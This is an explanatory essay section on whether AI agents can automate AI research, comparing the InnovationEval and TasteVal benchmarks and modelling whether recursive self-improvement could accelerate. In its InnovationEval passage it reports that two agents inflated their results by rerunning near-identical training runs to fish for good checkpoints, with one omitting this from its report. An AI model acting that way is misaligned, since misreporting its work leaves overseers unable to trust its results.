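### Two tests from October 2026

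In all of these examples, the agent had a working system and a number to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more ambitious test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a new training method. The agent's method is then compared with one that people published after the agent's training data ended. In the first version, the published method was SDPO, the method in which a model uses feedback to locate the mistake in its own failed answer.

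Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 150 runs as long as those in SDPO's original comparison with GRPO, if the GPUs were similar. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out the improvement from repeated runs, only 15% remained. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't help.

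Both agents exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. A person therefore has to check the work, which removes some of the benefit of automating it.

The models had difficulty implementing the idea as well as having it. The newer GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the SDPO paper and reimplemented part of the method, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 was given the text of the paper and also fell short.

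In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about AI models as researchers in the same month. They wrote eight problems, such as fine-tuning a model or choosing data for pre-training, and measured how well a model plans experiments and interprets the results. The same separate coding agent runs everyone's experiments. For comparison, they recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt.

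Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency by how much compute the stronger attempt needed to reach the weaker attempt's final score. If an expert uses all 40 GPU-hours and the model gets the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the GPU, and the experts' attempts cost $9,123.

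| | InnovationEval | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a training method | Get the best score on a set problem |
| The model's part | Everything from the idea to the code | Planning experiments and interpreting them |
| GPU-hours per attempt | 3,000 | 40 |
| Internet access | No | Yes |
| Standard of comparison | A successful published method | The best expert with the same budget |
| Best result | 15% of the method's gain | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency |

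The two results are compatible because TasteVal rewards the skilled use of known methods. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the submissions with the literature, it found none with a completely new component. But none of the experts' submissions had one either, and 72% of them combined published components essentially unchanged, which is probably sensible with 40 GPU-hours.

InnovationEval sets a higher standard. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it worked, and many other ideas from the same year presumably didn't. A typical group of researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to find anything as good. The 15% shows that agents can't yet reliably match a good paper, but no human group worked under the same conditions, so we can't conclude that agents are worse than an average researcher. The models tested were also older than Opus 5.5.

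TasteVal gives every researcher a quick and accurate score on practice data, which is rare in real research. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from two earlier Claude models, which had to build their own tests. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and that of Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. The experts had the score, so the comparison is unfair to the models, and with only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant. Still, it suggests that agents depend heavily on having a good measure of success.

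The speed of improvement also depends on the measure. The efficiency of the best models on TasteVal has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no clear acceleration. Newer models reach a good result much sooner but don't improve on it much. They are also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, which Fable 5.1 rarely did.

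Results from other tests of open-ended research are closer to InnovationEval's. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* article, describes a test in which Sayash Kapoor's group at Princeton gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' authors scored its work two out of six and one out of six. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and wrote a decent literature review. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, and left much of its time and compute unused. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models had missed the target on a new set of 25 machine-learning research problems, in which agents have 12 hours and must devise their own measures of success.

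### When progress feeds on itself

If AI systems become good at this research, each improvement could speed up the next. Experiments have not shown this on a large scale. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but that existing studies do not establish reliable acceleration. Forecasts therefore rely on a simple growth model.

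Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a model with one main number, r, the return to research effort. Each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But doubling efficiency again requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

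2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from doubling all past effort | 1.41x | 2.83x |
| Growth in total effort needed to double efficiency | 4x | 1.59x |
| Length of second doubling | 2 months | 0.79 months |
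| Length of third doubling | 4 months | 0.63 months |
| Length of fourth doubling | 8 months | 0.50 months |
| Time for all four doublings | 15 months | 2.9 months |

With r = 1.5, efficiency rises a thousandfold in about 4.4 months, and the formula gives an infinite value after 4.8 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then. With r = 0.5, progress keeps slowing, but efficiency still rises 13-fold in the first year, which is faster than Epoch AI's best guess for current software progress. Research could therefore be fast for a while even with strongly diminishing returns.

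Forethought reports Epoch AI's central estimates of r for several kinds of software: 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in their skill and equipment.

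*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a simpler way to estimate the return, r. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. The staff of leading AI companies has recently grown two- to threefold a year. If research effort triples every year, a 3x yearly gain in efficiency means r = 1. Byrnes's figure of 1.3x for core methods would give ln 1.3/ln 3 ≈ 0.24, and Epoch AI's best guess of 10x would give 2.1. Whether progress would feed on itself therefore depends on which estimate of language models' improvement is right. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that r exceeds 1, but describes the data as weak and the models as flawed, and argues that targeted experiments are the best way forward.

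### The need for larger training runs

Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that all these estimates attribute the rise in efficiency to research effort, although part of that rise came from using old ideas in ever larger training runs. For example, with compute growing 4.1x a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.5x a year without any new research.

Suppose that measured efficiency rose 3x a year, giving an estimate of r = 1.5, but that 1.5x of the yearly gain came from scaling up the Transformer. Research then explains only about 2x a year, and r falls to about 0.9, which means progress slows down instead of accelerating. If the chips stay fixed, as the model assumes, the gain from scaling disappears.

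Experiments also need compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training. Ho adds that many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. Even a million AI researchers would therefore have to wait for large tests.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute, so the same chips can do more of them as research progresses. Ho considers other ways round the problem. AI researchers might find designs that save a lot of compute at today's scale, or many smaller improvements that work at any scale. Better training data might also raise capabilities without larger training runs. He thinks finding such designs is probably hard, since people would otherwise have found them already. He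 now considers an explosive feedback loop less likely than before, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year at about 15%.

Another reply, suggested by TasteVal, is that better researchers get more out of each experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the current figure at 9%, but this leaves out improvements in the choice of experiments. On TasteVal, the efficiency of experiments has recently doubled every 4.6 points on the index, or about 16% per point. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, in a fully automated laboratory, this could make progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range of returns to research quality.

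Their calculation assumes that skill on small problems that can be scored quickly improves as fast as skill in research on the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason to doubt this. It predicts that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with architectures, which take a lot of resources to test. If two parts of a system each account for half its cost and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. The calculation also depends on removing people from the process. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers and experiments take more than about 30%, the loop doesn't sustain itself at any return in the estimated range.
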